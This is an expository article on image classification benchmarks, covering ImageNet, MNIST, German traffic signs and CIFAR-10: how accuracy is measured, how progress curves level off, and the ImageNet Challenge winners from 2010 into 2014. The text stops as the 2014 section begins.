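# Image classification benchmarks: how accuracy rose from 2010, why it levelled off, and what the levelling off means

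## How image classification benchmarks work and how progress on them is plotted

Image classification is the task of naming the object in a photograph, given a fixed list of possible names. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with known answers and a rule for scoring. The best known is ImageNet. Its makers used part of it for a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ImageNet Challenge). Scores rose steeply after 2012, when neural networks became the dominant method, and then by smaller and smaller steps. This levelling off could mean that systems had learned the task, that the test could no longer measure improvement, or that researchers had moved on to other problems.

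### Classifiers and the images they learn from

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and computes a score for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its first guess, the next highest its second, and so on. It cannot answer outside the list, so a classifier with a thousand classes will pick one of them even if the picture shows something else.

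An image classifier learns its rules from labelled images. It contains adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them so that the right class scores higher. A program with enough weights can memorise its training images, which makes its score on them nearly worthless, so researchers hold back a test set that plays no part in training. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains that the share of mistakes on the test set is used to estimate the share of mistakes on all images of that kind, which nobody can measure directly. With 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error from random sampling is at most about one percentage point either way. Researchers use a third portion, the validation set, to choose between versions of a system, for example how many layers it has or how long to train it. Those choices fit the validation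 images slightly too well, so the score on them drifts upward. The same thing happens to a test set that people consult repeatedly. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, quotes a 1973 warning against "training on the testing data".

The big gains after 2012 came from a kind of classifier called a convolutional network. It examines an image with filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three. The network lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the results, then shifts the filter along and repeats this across the whole image. The sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that detects an edge in the top left corner also detects it in the bottom right.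 The next layer applies its own filters to the grids from the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and many layers up a filter may respond to something like an ear or a wheel. A final layer converts the last grids into a score for each class. Training sets the weights of all the layers together, whereas earlier systems fed image features designed by people into a fairly simple classifier. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest, puts the turning point at 2012, when a convolutional network with 60 million weights won.

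### How ImageNet came about

Training a network of that size takes many labelled photographs. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to collect them on a larger scale than anyone had tried with clean labels. They took their classes from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms by meaning and arranges the meanings in a tree, with husky under working dog, working dog under dog, and so on up to mammal. They planned to find 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries. The 2009 version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 classes. By August 2014, ImageNet had about 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes.

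The team searched the web for pictures of each class. They sent the class's synonyms to several search engines, added a word from the parent class where that made sense ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten matched the class, so they collected more than 10,000 candidates per class on average and paid people to sort them.

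Some 49,000 workers from 167 countries did the sorting through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw a set of candidate pictures and the definition of one class, and marked every picture that contained such an object, regardless of what else was in view. Several workers judged each picture, and the number who had to agree depended on the class. Deng and colleagues first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each class, then used the results to calculate how reliable a given set of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat.

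The search query set each image's label, and workers only confirmed or rejected it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that workers did not know what the other classes were. ImageNet-1k, the part of the collection that became the benchmark, includes 24 breeds of terrier. People who don't know that two near-identical breeds are both on the list will often say yes to each when asked about the same picture. An independent check in 2009 found 99.7% of labels correct across 80 sampled classes, but later relabelling made that figure hard to believe for the benchmark.

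### From ImageNet to ImageNet-1k

The contest needed a smaller, fixed set of classes. For 2010 the organisers drew 1,000 at random from those available and removed the obscure ones. No class could be an ancestor of another in the tree, so "dog" and "husky" could not both appear. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, partly to remove ones like "New Zealand beach" that have no clear location within a picture, because a new task that year required systems to locate objects. In 2012 they replaced some classes with 90 dog breeds to test fine distinctions. The list has not changed since, and "ImageNet" usually refers to this 2012 version.

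ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class). The training images came directly from ImageNet. The organisers collected the other images separately by the same method and split them at random into validation and test sets, so those two sets differ only by chance.

The contest organizers published the validation labels but withheld the test labels. To get a test score, a team had to submit its predictions to a server, and could do so only a limited number of times. This made sense for a contest but was awkward for everyday research, especially when researchers already had 50,000 very similar images with public labels. *Ristretto* (2016), a paper on fitting convolutional networks to cheaper hardware, describes the private test set as being for official scores and the validation set for researchers'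 own testing. Recht and colleagues found that by 2019 most publications reported validation accuracy. The practice has continued since the contest ended. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) still lists the test labels as withheld, and *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses the validation images as its test set and takes a new validation set of 50,000 images from the training data.

That last step guards against tuning to the test images within a single paper, but not across the field, which has been selecting the best models on the same 50,000 public images for more than a decade. Nearly every ImageNet score after the contest years comes from these images, so some of the rise could in principle be adaptive overfitting, meaning gains that come from repeated tuning to one set of images and disappear on new ones. Measuring how much requires testing the models on new images.

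### One label, five guesses

The main score in the contest was top-5 error. Each image *i* has one label, *C*ᵢ, and the system returns five guesses, *c*ᵢ₁ to *c*ᵢ₅. Let *d* be 0 if a guess matches the label and 1 if it does not. Over *N* images,

error = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ minⱼ *d*(*c*ᵢⱼ, *C*ᵢ)

The minimum over *j* is 0 if any of the five guesses is correct, so the formula gives the share of images for which all five are wrong. Top-1 error uses only the first guess, and top-1 accuracy is 100% minus top-1 error. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%, and a top-5 accuracy of 0.5% if the five guesses were all different.

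Systems are allowed five guesses because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture of a strawberry and an apple that is labelled "strawberry". "Apple" would also be a correct answer, and nothing in the picture shows which fruit the label names. With five guesses, a system can list both. When Tsipras and colleagues had people go through 10,000 validation images, more than a fifth contained objects from two or more of the classes.

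Top-5 accuracy is too lenient on images with only one object, because a system can make four wrong guesses and still score full marks, while top-1 is too harsh on images with many objects. The organisers also tried a third measure that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5. The choice of measure hardly mattered for ranking systems, but it matters a good deal for claims about how close a system is to 100%.

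### The state-of-the-art curve

Researchers usually plot progress on a benchmark as a state-of-the-art curve, which shows the best score reported up to each date and so never falls. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied these curves in computer vision and language processing, using results from the website Papers With Code. They sorted 1,079 of them by shape: 460 looked like steady growth, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a while before a late jump.

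A curve of record scores leaves out systems that are cheaper or easier to understand unless they also set a record. Taking the maximum also favours luck, since the best score among twenty equally good systems will be slightly above their common level. The curve also depends on records being reported and collected. When Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers against Papers With Code, they estimated that the site held only about a third of record-setting results. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in their data, barely half had results from three or more points in time.

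The third of these gaps is the most likely to mislead someone reading a flat stretch. A curve can level off because methods have stopped improving, because scores have reached the maximum the benchmark allows, or because researchers have lost interest and stopped reporting results. All three look the same on the plot. A count of how many groups were still submitting results would help to distinguish them, but the curve does not show this.

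People can disagree about whether a curve is flat. Ott and colleagues chose ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, but the same paper cites the 2021 report of the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which described gains on computer vision benchmarks as flattening. The choice of vertical axis can explain part of such a disagreement.

### The same progress on three scales

Take an invented field that halves its error every two years, without ever speeding up or slowing down.

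| Year | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Error | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | | 40% | 0.41 | |
| 2 | 80% | 20 | 20% | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 3.66 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 4.37 | 0.71 |

Accuracy on image classification benchmarks rises steeply at first, but it must eventually flatten because it cannot exceed 100%. The same results form a straight line when plotted as error on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. They can also be plotted as log-odds, the natural logarithm of accuracy divided by error. The log-odds line bends a little at the start and is then almost straight. This scale treats both ends of the accuracy range alike, so a rise from 1% to 2% covers the same distance as a rise from 98% to 99%.

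None of the three scales is the true one. Between years 8 and 10 the number of errors halves again, which matters to someone who must correct each one by hand. But only about one more photograph in a hundred is classified correctly, a small gain for someone who cares about the total. Recht and colleagues prefer the probit scale, a close relative of log-odds, because it is in a sense more natural for probabilities. They illustrate it with a toy model in which every system has a skill and every image a difficulty, both on an open-ended scale. In the simplest version, where all images are equally hard, raising skill in equal steps takes accuracy from 50% to 84%, then 98%, then 99.9%. They don't offer the model as an actual explanation, but it shows that accuracy can appear to level off while skill improves steadily.

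Changing the axis does not straighten every curve that levels off. Suppose that 2% of the labels in the invented benchmark are wrong, so that a system loses those points even when it correctly names what is in the image. Halving the mistakes on the remaining images between years 8 and 10 then lowers measured error from about 4.5% to 3.2%, a fall of little more than a quarter, and the straight line on the logarithmic plot begins to bend. The benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system could get by always naming an object that is present, and it can be well below 100%. If a curve levels off only in plain accuracy, the cause may just be that accuracy has little room left to rise. If it levels off on all three scales, either progress has slowed or accuracy is near the ceiling.

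### Flattening, saturation and stagnation

Writers use these words loosely, and Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that the field had no agreed working definition of saturation. Flattening is the simplest of the three terms. It means that the rise in the state-of-the-art curve slows markedly, whatever the reason.

If the gaps between the top scores on a benchmark at a given moment are within the noise, the benchmark is saturated when those scores are near the ceiling and stagnant when they are far below it. For example, a test whose labels allow at most 99.2% is saturated when the five best systems are bunched around 99%. If they were bunched around 70%, the test would be stagnant, and a new method might still separate the top scores. Ott and colleagues use "stagnation" more broadly, to cover lost interest as well as stalled technique. Neither term depends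 on whether systems match human accuracy, since systems above the human score may still differ measurably from one another.

Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues argue that it means the task is solved if the benchmark was a valid test of it, though that conclusion depends heavily on the benchmark's validity. Distinguishing saturation from stagnation also requires knowing the highest achievable score, which is unknown for most benchmarks. Their numerical index substitutes the best score so far, so the leading system is at the maximum by definition. ImageNet is an exception because several groups have re-examined its images.

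## Small-image benchmarks: MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10

Accuracy on several image benchmarks neared its limit before it did on ImageNet, or at about the same time. Their pictures were much smaller and their classes far fewer, so researchers could train networks on them years before they could on ImageNet. Three of the best known are MNIST (handwritten digits), a set of German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

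### MNIST from 12% error to 0.1%

The digits in MNIST come from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Census Bureau employees wrote one collection and high-school students the other. NIST meant the first for training and the second for testing, but the employees wrote much more neatly, so a program's score depended heavily on which collection it had learned from. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun et al. (1998) describe mixing the two in equal parts, with no writer appearing in both the training and test sets. They shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it in a 28-by-28 greyscale image. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

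A linear classifier, which gives each pixel a weight for each digit and picks the digit with the largest sum, got 12.0% of the test images wrong. Finding the most similar training images and copying their label lowered the error to 5.0%. A convolutional network called LeNet-5 got 0.95% wrong, and 0.8% after 540,000 randomly shifted, squeezed or slanted copies of the training images were added to its training set. Combining three networks lowered the error to 0.7%. LeCun et al. put the uncertainty of these figures at about 0.1 points, so the last two results were already hard to tell apart.

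LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, kept a public list of results up to 2012, and later papers continue the series.

| Year | System | Test error | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Three combined convolutional networks | 0.7% | 70 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network with elastic distortions | 0.4% | 40 |
| 2010 | Large non-convolutional network, trained on a graphics card | 0.35% | 35 |
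| 2011 | Committee of 7 convolutional networks | 0.27% | 27 |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% | 23 |
| 2013 | Combined networks | 0.21% | 21 |
| 2018 | 30 networks of random design | 0.18% | 18 |
| 2020 | Best group out of 32 networks | 0.13% | 13 |
| 2020 | Best group of nine networks | 0.09% | 9 |

Plotted as accuracy, this curve has been almost flat since 1998, twelve years before the first ImageNet Challenge. A logarithmic plot of error shows continued improvement. Error fell by a factor of about 1.75 between 1998 and 2003, by the same factor between 2003 and 2012, and again between 2012 and the first of the 2020 results. Progress was slower after 2003, when each such reduction took eight or nine years instead of five.

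Graphics cards made the steps from 2010 to 2012 possible. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) made six extra versions of the dataset by squeezing or stretching the digits to fixed widths. They trained five networks on each of the seven versions and averaged the outputs of all 35 to form a committee. Each network took almost 14 hours to train. A single network made 44 mistakes on average, while the committee made 23, since averaging can correct mistakes that the networks don't share. For 20 of the 23, the right digit was the committee's second choice. Many of the digits it missed had broken or strange strokes, or wrong labels.

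Cireşan and colleagues called this the first result close to human performance, which they put at about 0.2% error. But Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, stresses that this figure is an estimate, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that people recognise essentially all the digits.

### What thirteen mistakes can show

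*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes MNIST as essentially solved and gives the accuracy of current methods as about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. In *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, Byerly, Kalganova and Dear (2020) reached that accuracy by training 32 copies of a network from different random starting weights and letting every possible group of them vote, which gave more than four billion groups. In the most successful setting, 184 groups made 13 mistakes, while the single networks averaged about 23. Byerly and colleagues found the 184 by looking at their test scores, so a group chosen without the test labels would probably have done worse.

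*An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reported 99.91% accuracy, which Hajnal still listed as the best published result in late 2025. An, Lee and colleagues also picked their networks by test accuracy. When they instead drew three networks at random, one of each design, the combination made about 20 mistakes on average rather than nine.

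Even without this selection, 13 mistakes are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the 10,000 images are a random sample of such digits, a system that gets 13 wrong could have a true error rate from about 0.07% to 0.22%, at 95% confidence. Every record error rate since 2013 falls within that range.

Testing two systems on the same images gives a sharper comparison, as Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, explain. Images that both systems get right, or both get wrong, are no help in deciding which is better. Let *a* be the number of images that only the first system gets wrong and *b* the number that only the second gets wrong. The first system is worse, with 95% confidence, if

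*a* − *b* ≥ 1.7 × √(*a* + *b*)

By this formula, four extra mistakes are enough if *a* is 4 and *b* is 0. But the formula is an approximation that works poorly on tiny counts, and four is slightly too few. A fair coin lands heads four times in a row once in sixteen tries, which is more often than the one-in-twenty limit for 95% confidence. Five heads in a row come up only once in 32 tries, so five extra mistakes would be enough if *b* is still 0.

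To apply the formula to the records in the table, suppose that any two record holders share only five mistakes, the number of test digits that all 96 of Byerly and colleagues' better networks misread. Comparing 23 mistakes with 13 then gives *a* = 18 and *b* = 8, and the difference of 10 is slightly more than the 8.7 required. Comparing 13 with nine gives *a* = 8 and *b* = 4, a difference of 4 where the formula requires 5.9. So MNIST can still separate the 2020 systems from the 2012 one, if we ignore how the systems were picked, but it cannot rank the 2020 systems against each other. The 96 networks gave identical answers on 9,912 of the 10,000 images, so all the differences among them came from the remaining 88.

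MNIST is therefore saturated. *Efficient-CapsNet* (2021) reports an average accuracy of 99.74% for a small network and says that further improvements in the test score "have no significant meaning".

Researchers had by then been tuning systems to the same 10,000 test images for over two decades, so adaptive overfitting was a worry. MNIST's makers had prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the rest had since gone missing. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the other 50,000 from NIST's original files, which allowed an unusually clean check because the images had the same origin and nobody had ever tuned to them. Error rates rose a little, from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best system they tried and from 0.82% to 1.08% for a version of LeNet-5, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Recht and colleagues likewise found that rankings largely held on newly collected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet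 images.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the rise in error to repeated use of the test set. Chance may have contributed, since error also rose, from 2.95% to 3.19%, for a method that copies the label of similar training images and has almost nothing to tune. Either way, overfitting can explain only a very small part of the fall from 12%. It matters much more when comparing the most accurate models, because eight extra mistakes per 10,000 is twice the gap between the two records of 2020.

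### The traffic sign contest of 2011

A year before a convolutional network first won the ImageNet Challenge, a committee of such networks beat people at recognising German traffic signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues ran the contest and described it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They took 51,840 images in 43 classes from about ten hours of video filmed from a car. The camera filmed each sign many times as the car approached, first small and far away, then large and often blurred, and they kept 30 frames of each sign. They put all 30 in the same part of the dataset so that a program couldn't score well by recognising a particular sign it had seen in training.

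More than 20 teams entered an online round, and the final took place at a neural network conference. Cireşan's team used 25 networks and won with an accuracy of 99.46%, misclassifying 68 of 12,630 test images.

The organisers measured human accuracy in two ways. They divided the test images among 32 people, about 400 each, who averaged 98.84%. Some people may have had harder images than others, so the organisers also gave eight people the same 500 images and asked the best of them to classify the whole test set over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%. When Cireşan and colleagues wrote that people made twice as many errors as their committee, they were comparing it with the average. The best person made about 99 errors to the committee's 68, a smaller but still statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). Every other program in the final scored lower than that person, including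 the runner-up, also a convolutional network, at 98.31%.

The committee's advantage over people lay largely in reading tiny, poor pictures of a kind that drivers never have to judge. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, especially in images too small for the digits to be legible, and that person made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels. More than 15% of the committee's errors were on a single diamond-shaped sign, because overexposure had washed out its yellow centre, but people recognise that sign easily by its shape. Stallkamp and colleagues point out that the test was unfamiliar to the participants and unlike real traffic.

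This probably helps explain why the result drew less notice than ImageNet did later. Traffic signs come in a few standard shapes and colours designed to be easy to recognise, and a simple linear classifier using measurements of edge directions already reached 95.68%. Computers were also already known to do well on narrow tasks. Parikh and Zitnick (2010) had compared people with programs on several image datasets and found the programs close to human accuracy on what they called contrived ones, but far behind on more realistic ones. A win on traffic signs was consistent with that finding, as a win on a thousand classes of everyday photographs would not have been. The ImageNet Challenge was also held every year, and ImageNet (2017) reports 35 entries in 2010 and 172 in 2016.

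The traffic sign contest's leaderboard stayed open after the contest ended, but GTSRB's *Results* page shows only two later entries, the better of them at 99.71%. That score leaves about 37 mistakes, so there was little room to improve, but with only two new entries the leaderboard would have looked flat anyway. The levelling off therefore reflects a shortage of attempts at least as much as a limit on what systems could do.

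### CIFAR-10 and a forecast that failed

Models took longer to reach near-perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, which dates from 2009. It has 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels. The objects vary much more than digits or signs. One picture may show a whole bird at a distance and another only a bird's head, and the subject may be off-centre in either.

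In 2011 the best programs classified about 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. To see how well a person would do, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy classified 400 images himself. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he reports getting about 94% right and calls some of the ones he missed "really unfair". With a sample of 400, the margin of error is a little over two percentage points either way, and the result comes from only one person.

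Karpathy also predicted that it would be hard for programs to get past 80%, though they might eventually reach 85 to 90%. His main reason was that the training set was too small to contain examples of everything the test required, which he concluded after looking up the training images nearest to a given test image. The leading method also seemed to be nearing its limit. It sorted small patches of the images into typical patterns and classified each photograph by the patterns in it, and going from 1,600 patterns to 4,000 had raised accuracy only from 77% to 80%.

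| Date | Best accuracy | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 80% | about 2,000 |
| February 2012 | 88.8% | 1,121 |
| February 2013 | 90.6% | 938 |
| December 2014 | 96.5% | 347 |
| May 2018 | 98.5% | 148 |
| November 2018 | 99.0% | 100 |
| 2021 | 99.5% | 50 |

Programs passed the top of Karpathy's predicted range within two years. In 2015 he added a note to his post saying the prediction was "way off", because the record was by then about 95%, slightly above his own score.

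The February 2012 result, again by Cireşan and colleagues, shows where the forecast went wrong. Shifting the training images at random by up to 5% of their width or height cut a network's error from 28% to 20%. Random scaling and rotation cut about three more points, and averaging eight networks brought the error to 11.2%. Karpathy had judged the field's prospects partly by a method that was levelling off. He may well have been right that the training set had too few examples, but researchers could make more by altering the ones they had, and they also had a method that learned its own features from them.

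From the end of 2014 to 2021, the number of mistakes fell by a factor of seven. Accuracy rose by only three percentage points over the same period, so its curve appears to level off on an ordinary plot. Across the whole decade, error halved slightly more often than every two years on average, much as it would in an idealised field where progress never slows.

Later CIFAR-10 scores are not directly comparable with those from 2011, because they partly measure how well a network can apply what it learned from other images. Byerly and colleagues noted that the leading systems used training images from outside the dataset and had tens or hundreds of millions of weights, against 1.5 million in their own network. The system that scored 99.5% was first trained on some 300 million other photographs, a step called pretraining, before it was trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

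### What researchers still use them for

MNIST remains popular because it is small, needs almost no preparation and is familiar to everyone in the field. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) recommends it for introductory exercises. It also serves as a first test of whether unusual methods work at all. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017) introduced a network that represents each feature by a group of numbers instead of a single one. Its error rate on MNIST was 0.25%, which was not a record, but it had only three layers, and earlier networks had needed more to do as well. *Bayesian perspectives for quantum states and application to ab initio quantum chemistry* (2025) applied a technique from quantum chemistry to the digits as an early sign that it could be useful outside chemistry. MNIST is so simple that failure on it strongly suggests something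 is wrong with a method, but success is only weak evidence of how the method would do on anything harder.

Researchers sometimes want data for which the right answer is beyond dispute. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes a statistical test, for use in intellectual property law, of whether machine-generated works are distinct from a given body of existing works. The paper first checks the test on MNIST, because it is safe to assume that images of different digits differ as groups.

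Other papers use the same images for a new task. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses sequential MNIST, in which a network receives the pixels one at a time and has to remember the earlier ones. *BHDD* (2026), a collection of handwritten Burmese digits, belongs to a family of datasets that also covers Kannada, Bengali, Arabic and Persian. MNIST's fixed format made results easy to compare. Programs made quite different kinds of mistakes on a set of cursive Japanese characters in the same format, which showed why other scripts need their own tests.

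Published claims also conflicted on which pairs of MNIST digits a linear classifier can separate without error, a basic question that stayed open for a surprisingly long time. Hajnal found that 38 of the 45 pairs in the training set can be separated, with exceptions including 3 and 5, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. A linear classifier cannot separate any digit from all the others at once without error.

CIFAR-10 is small enough for researchers to train the same network many times, so it is well suited to testing a single change. Byerly and colleagues trained ten networks with their new component and ten without it, and got average accuracies of 88.9% and 88.75%. Both were about ten points below the record, but the difference suggested that the component helped slightly (p = 0.02). Other teams have competed to train a network to a set accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the least time or at the lowest cost, and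 systems still differ widely on these measures.

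## The ImageNet Challenge, 2010 to 2017

The best-known gains in image classification came in the ImageNet Challenge. The winning entry's top-5 error, the share of test images for which all five of its guesses were wrong, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Fall (points) | Fall (relative) | Lead over runner-up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | | | 5.4 |
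| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 5.2 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 9.8 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 1.2 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% | 0.7 |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% | 0.01 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 0.04 |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 0.23 |

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning error for every year, and Russakovsky and colleagues give more exact figures up to 2014. All the entries in the table used only the training images the organisers supplied. From 2012 on, every winner was tested on the same 1,000 classes and 100,000 images. The class lists of 2010 and 2011 were different, so the first two falls in error are less certain than the others.

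### Hand-designed features in 2010 and 2011

The first winner, a team from the electronics company NEC and two American universities, used a program with several stages, most of them designed by hand. The program cut each image into many small patches and described each patch with a list of numbers. One type of description, SIFT, divides a patch into a four-by-four grid and adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers. Another, local binary patterns, records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is. The program then matched the patches against a dictionary of typical ones and combined the matches into one very long list for the whole image. Only the last stage, a linear classifier, learned anything about the classes.

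Xerox's European research centre came second in 2010, with an error of 33.6%, and won in 2011 with 25.8%. Its program measured how far an image's patches differed on average from typical patches, and how widely they varied, which keeps more detail than counting matches. This produced such a long list of numbers for each image that storing more than a million lists was a problem. The team compressed each list by cutting it into short pieces and replacing each piece with the index of the closest entry in a small table.

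This approach made no visible progress in 2012. The best entry that still relied on hand-designed features, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, and Xerox's had 27.1%, both slightly worse than the winning score of 2011. The organisers had replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, which may have made the test harder. Still, without the entry from Toronto, the contest would have looked nearly stagnant after three years, with three teams within a percentage point of each other at about 73% accuracy.

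### AlexNet in 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, and beat the runner-up by almost ten points. AlexNet took raw pixel values as input and learned all its features from the training images. It had eight layers with adjustable weights, of which the first five were convolutional. In the last three, every unit received the output of every unit in the previous layer.

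The network's accuracy depended on its depth. Removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about two points, even though each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the network's weights. More layers let a network combine features in more steps, while a linear classifier on top of fixed features learns only one such step.

A network of this size needed far more computing than a linear classifier. The team trained it on two graphics processors, chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once and so suit the repeated multiplications in a convolutional layer. Each had only three gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network between them. Training took five to six days. The team also sped up training by having each unit output its weighted sum if the sum was positive and zero otherwise. Networks with this simpler rule learned several times faster than those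 with the S-shaped functions that were then standard.

With 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images, AlexNet could easily have memorised its training set. The main protection against this was dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the last three layers for each training image. Since any other unit might be off, each unit had to be useful in many different combinations. At test time all the units were active, and their outputs were halved to compensate. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, much as Cireşan's team had done with CIFAR-10.

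A single copy of the network had a top-5 error of about 18% on the validation set. Averaging the predictions of five copies lowered this to the winning 16.4%. The team's other entry added two networks first trained on all of ImageNet's 2011 release, about 15 million images, which lowered the error to 15.3%. Even the single network had an error eight points lower than the next team's.

LeNet-5 and entries to the traffic sign contest had already used convolutional networks and training on graphics processors. ImageNet added enough labelled photographs to train a large network. The changes in the class list cannot explain the jump, because the Toronto team's network also had a much lower error than earlier methods on the 2010 version of the contest, the only one for which the organisers had released the test labels. Its error on those images was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner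 and 25.7% for the best method published since.

### How far AlexNet departed from the earlier trend

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* converts the jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. It belongs to the research group's wider study of sudden jumps in technology. The method draws a straight line through the best scores of 2010 and 2011, extends it to 2012, and calculates how many years later the line would have reached AlexNet's score. If *f* is the scale for measuring error and *e* the winning error in a given year, this amounts to

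extra years = [*f*(*e*₂₀₁₂) − *f*(*e*₂₀₁₁)] / [*f*(*e*₂₀₁₁) − *f*(*e*₂₀₁₀)] − 1

Subtracting 1 accounts for the year that passed. On the plain error rate, AlexNet's fall of 9.4 points was 3.9 times the previous year's fall of 2.4, so it was about three years ahead of schedule. It was four years ahead on a logarithmic scale and six if *f* is 1 divided by the error rate. AI Impacts considers the last two scales more plausible, since going from 50% error to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. All three figures are below the page's ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity.

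The earlier trend consists of only two data points, a weakness AI Impacts acknowledges. Any two points lie on a straight line, so they cannot be used to check whether progress was linear on one scale rather than another. The result is also very sensitive to the 2011 score. On the plain scale, the jump would shrink from three years to one and a half if Xerox had scored one point better, and grow to more than six if it had scored one point worse. A difference of that size could easily come from changes to the class list, since 321 entries changed between the first two contests.

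The Toronto team's test on the 2010 images avoids that problem because all three scores come from the same images. Putting 28.2%, 25.7% and 17.0% into the formula gives two and a half, three and a half, and nearly five years on the three scales. These results are a little lower than AI Impacts' figures but broadly similar.

AlexNet did more than bring forward a few years of slow progress, because the winning error rate fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015 than it had with AlexNet. If error had kept falling by 9% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2011, the winning error rate in 2015 would have been about 18%, and nobody would have reached that year's actual rate of 3.57% until about 2033.

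### Tuned networks in 2013

Most teams switched to convolutional networks within a year of AlexNet's 2012 win. Russakovsky and colleagues counted 24 teams in the 2013 contest, more than the 21 in the first three contests combined. Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task, nine beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%.

The winner was Clarifai, a company founded by Matthew Zeiler, who had just worked on similar networks with Rob Fergus at New York University. Its entry averaged several networks that followed AlexNet's general design but had better settings. Zeiler and Fergus had found those settings with a technique that traces a unit's output back through the layers to show which pattern of pixels produced it. In AlexNet, many first-layer filters had learned either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and the second layer contained artefacts because the first moved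 its filters across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. These two changes alone lowered the validation error of a single network from about 18% to 16.5%.

More training data helped Clarifai less than better settings did. Its entry trained on extra images had an error rate of 11.2%, half a percentage point below its main entry. A year earlier, extra data had lowered the Toronto team's error rate by 1.1 points.

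### GoogLeNet and VGG in 2014

In 2014, 36 teams entered, and the winning error rate was 43% lower than the year before. The top two teams both used much deeper networks than before, and each limited the number of weights and calculations in a different way.

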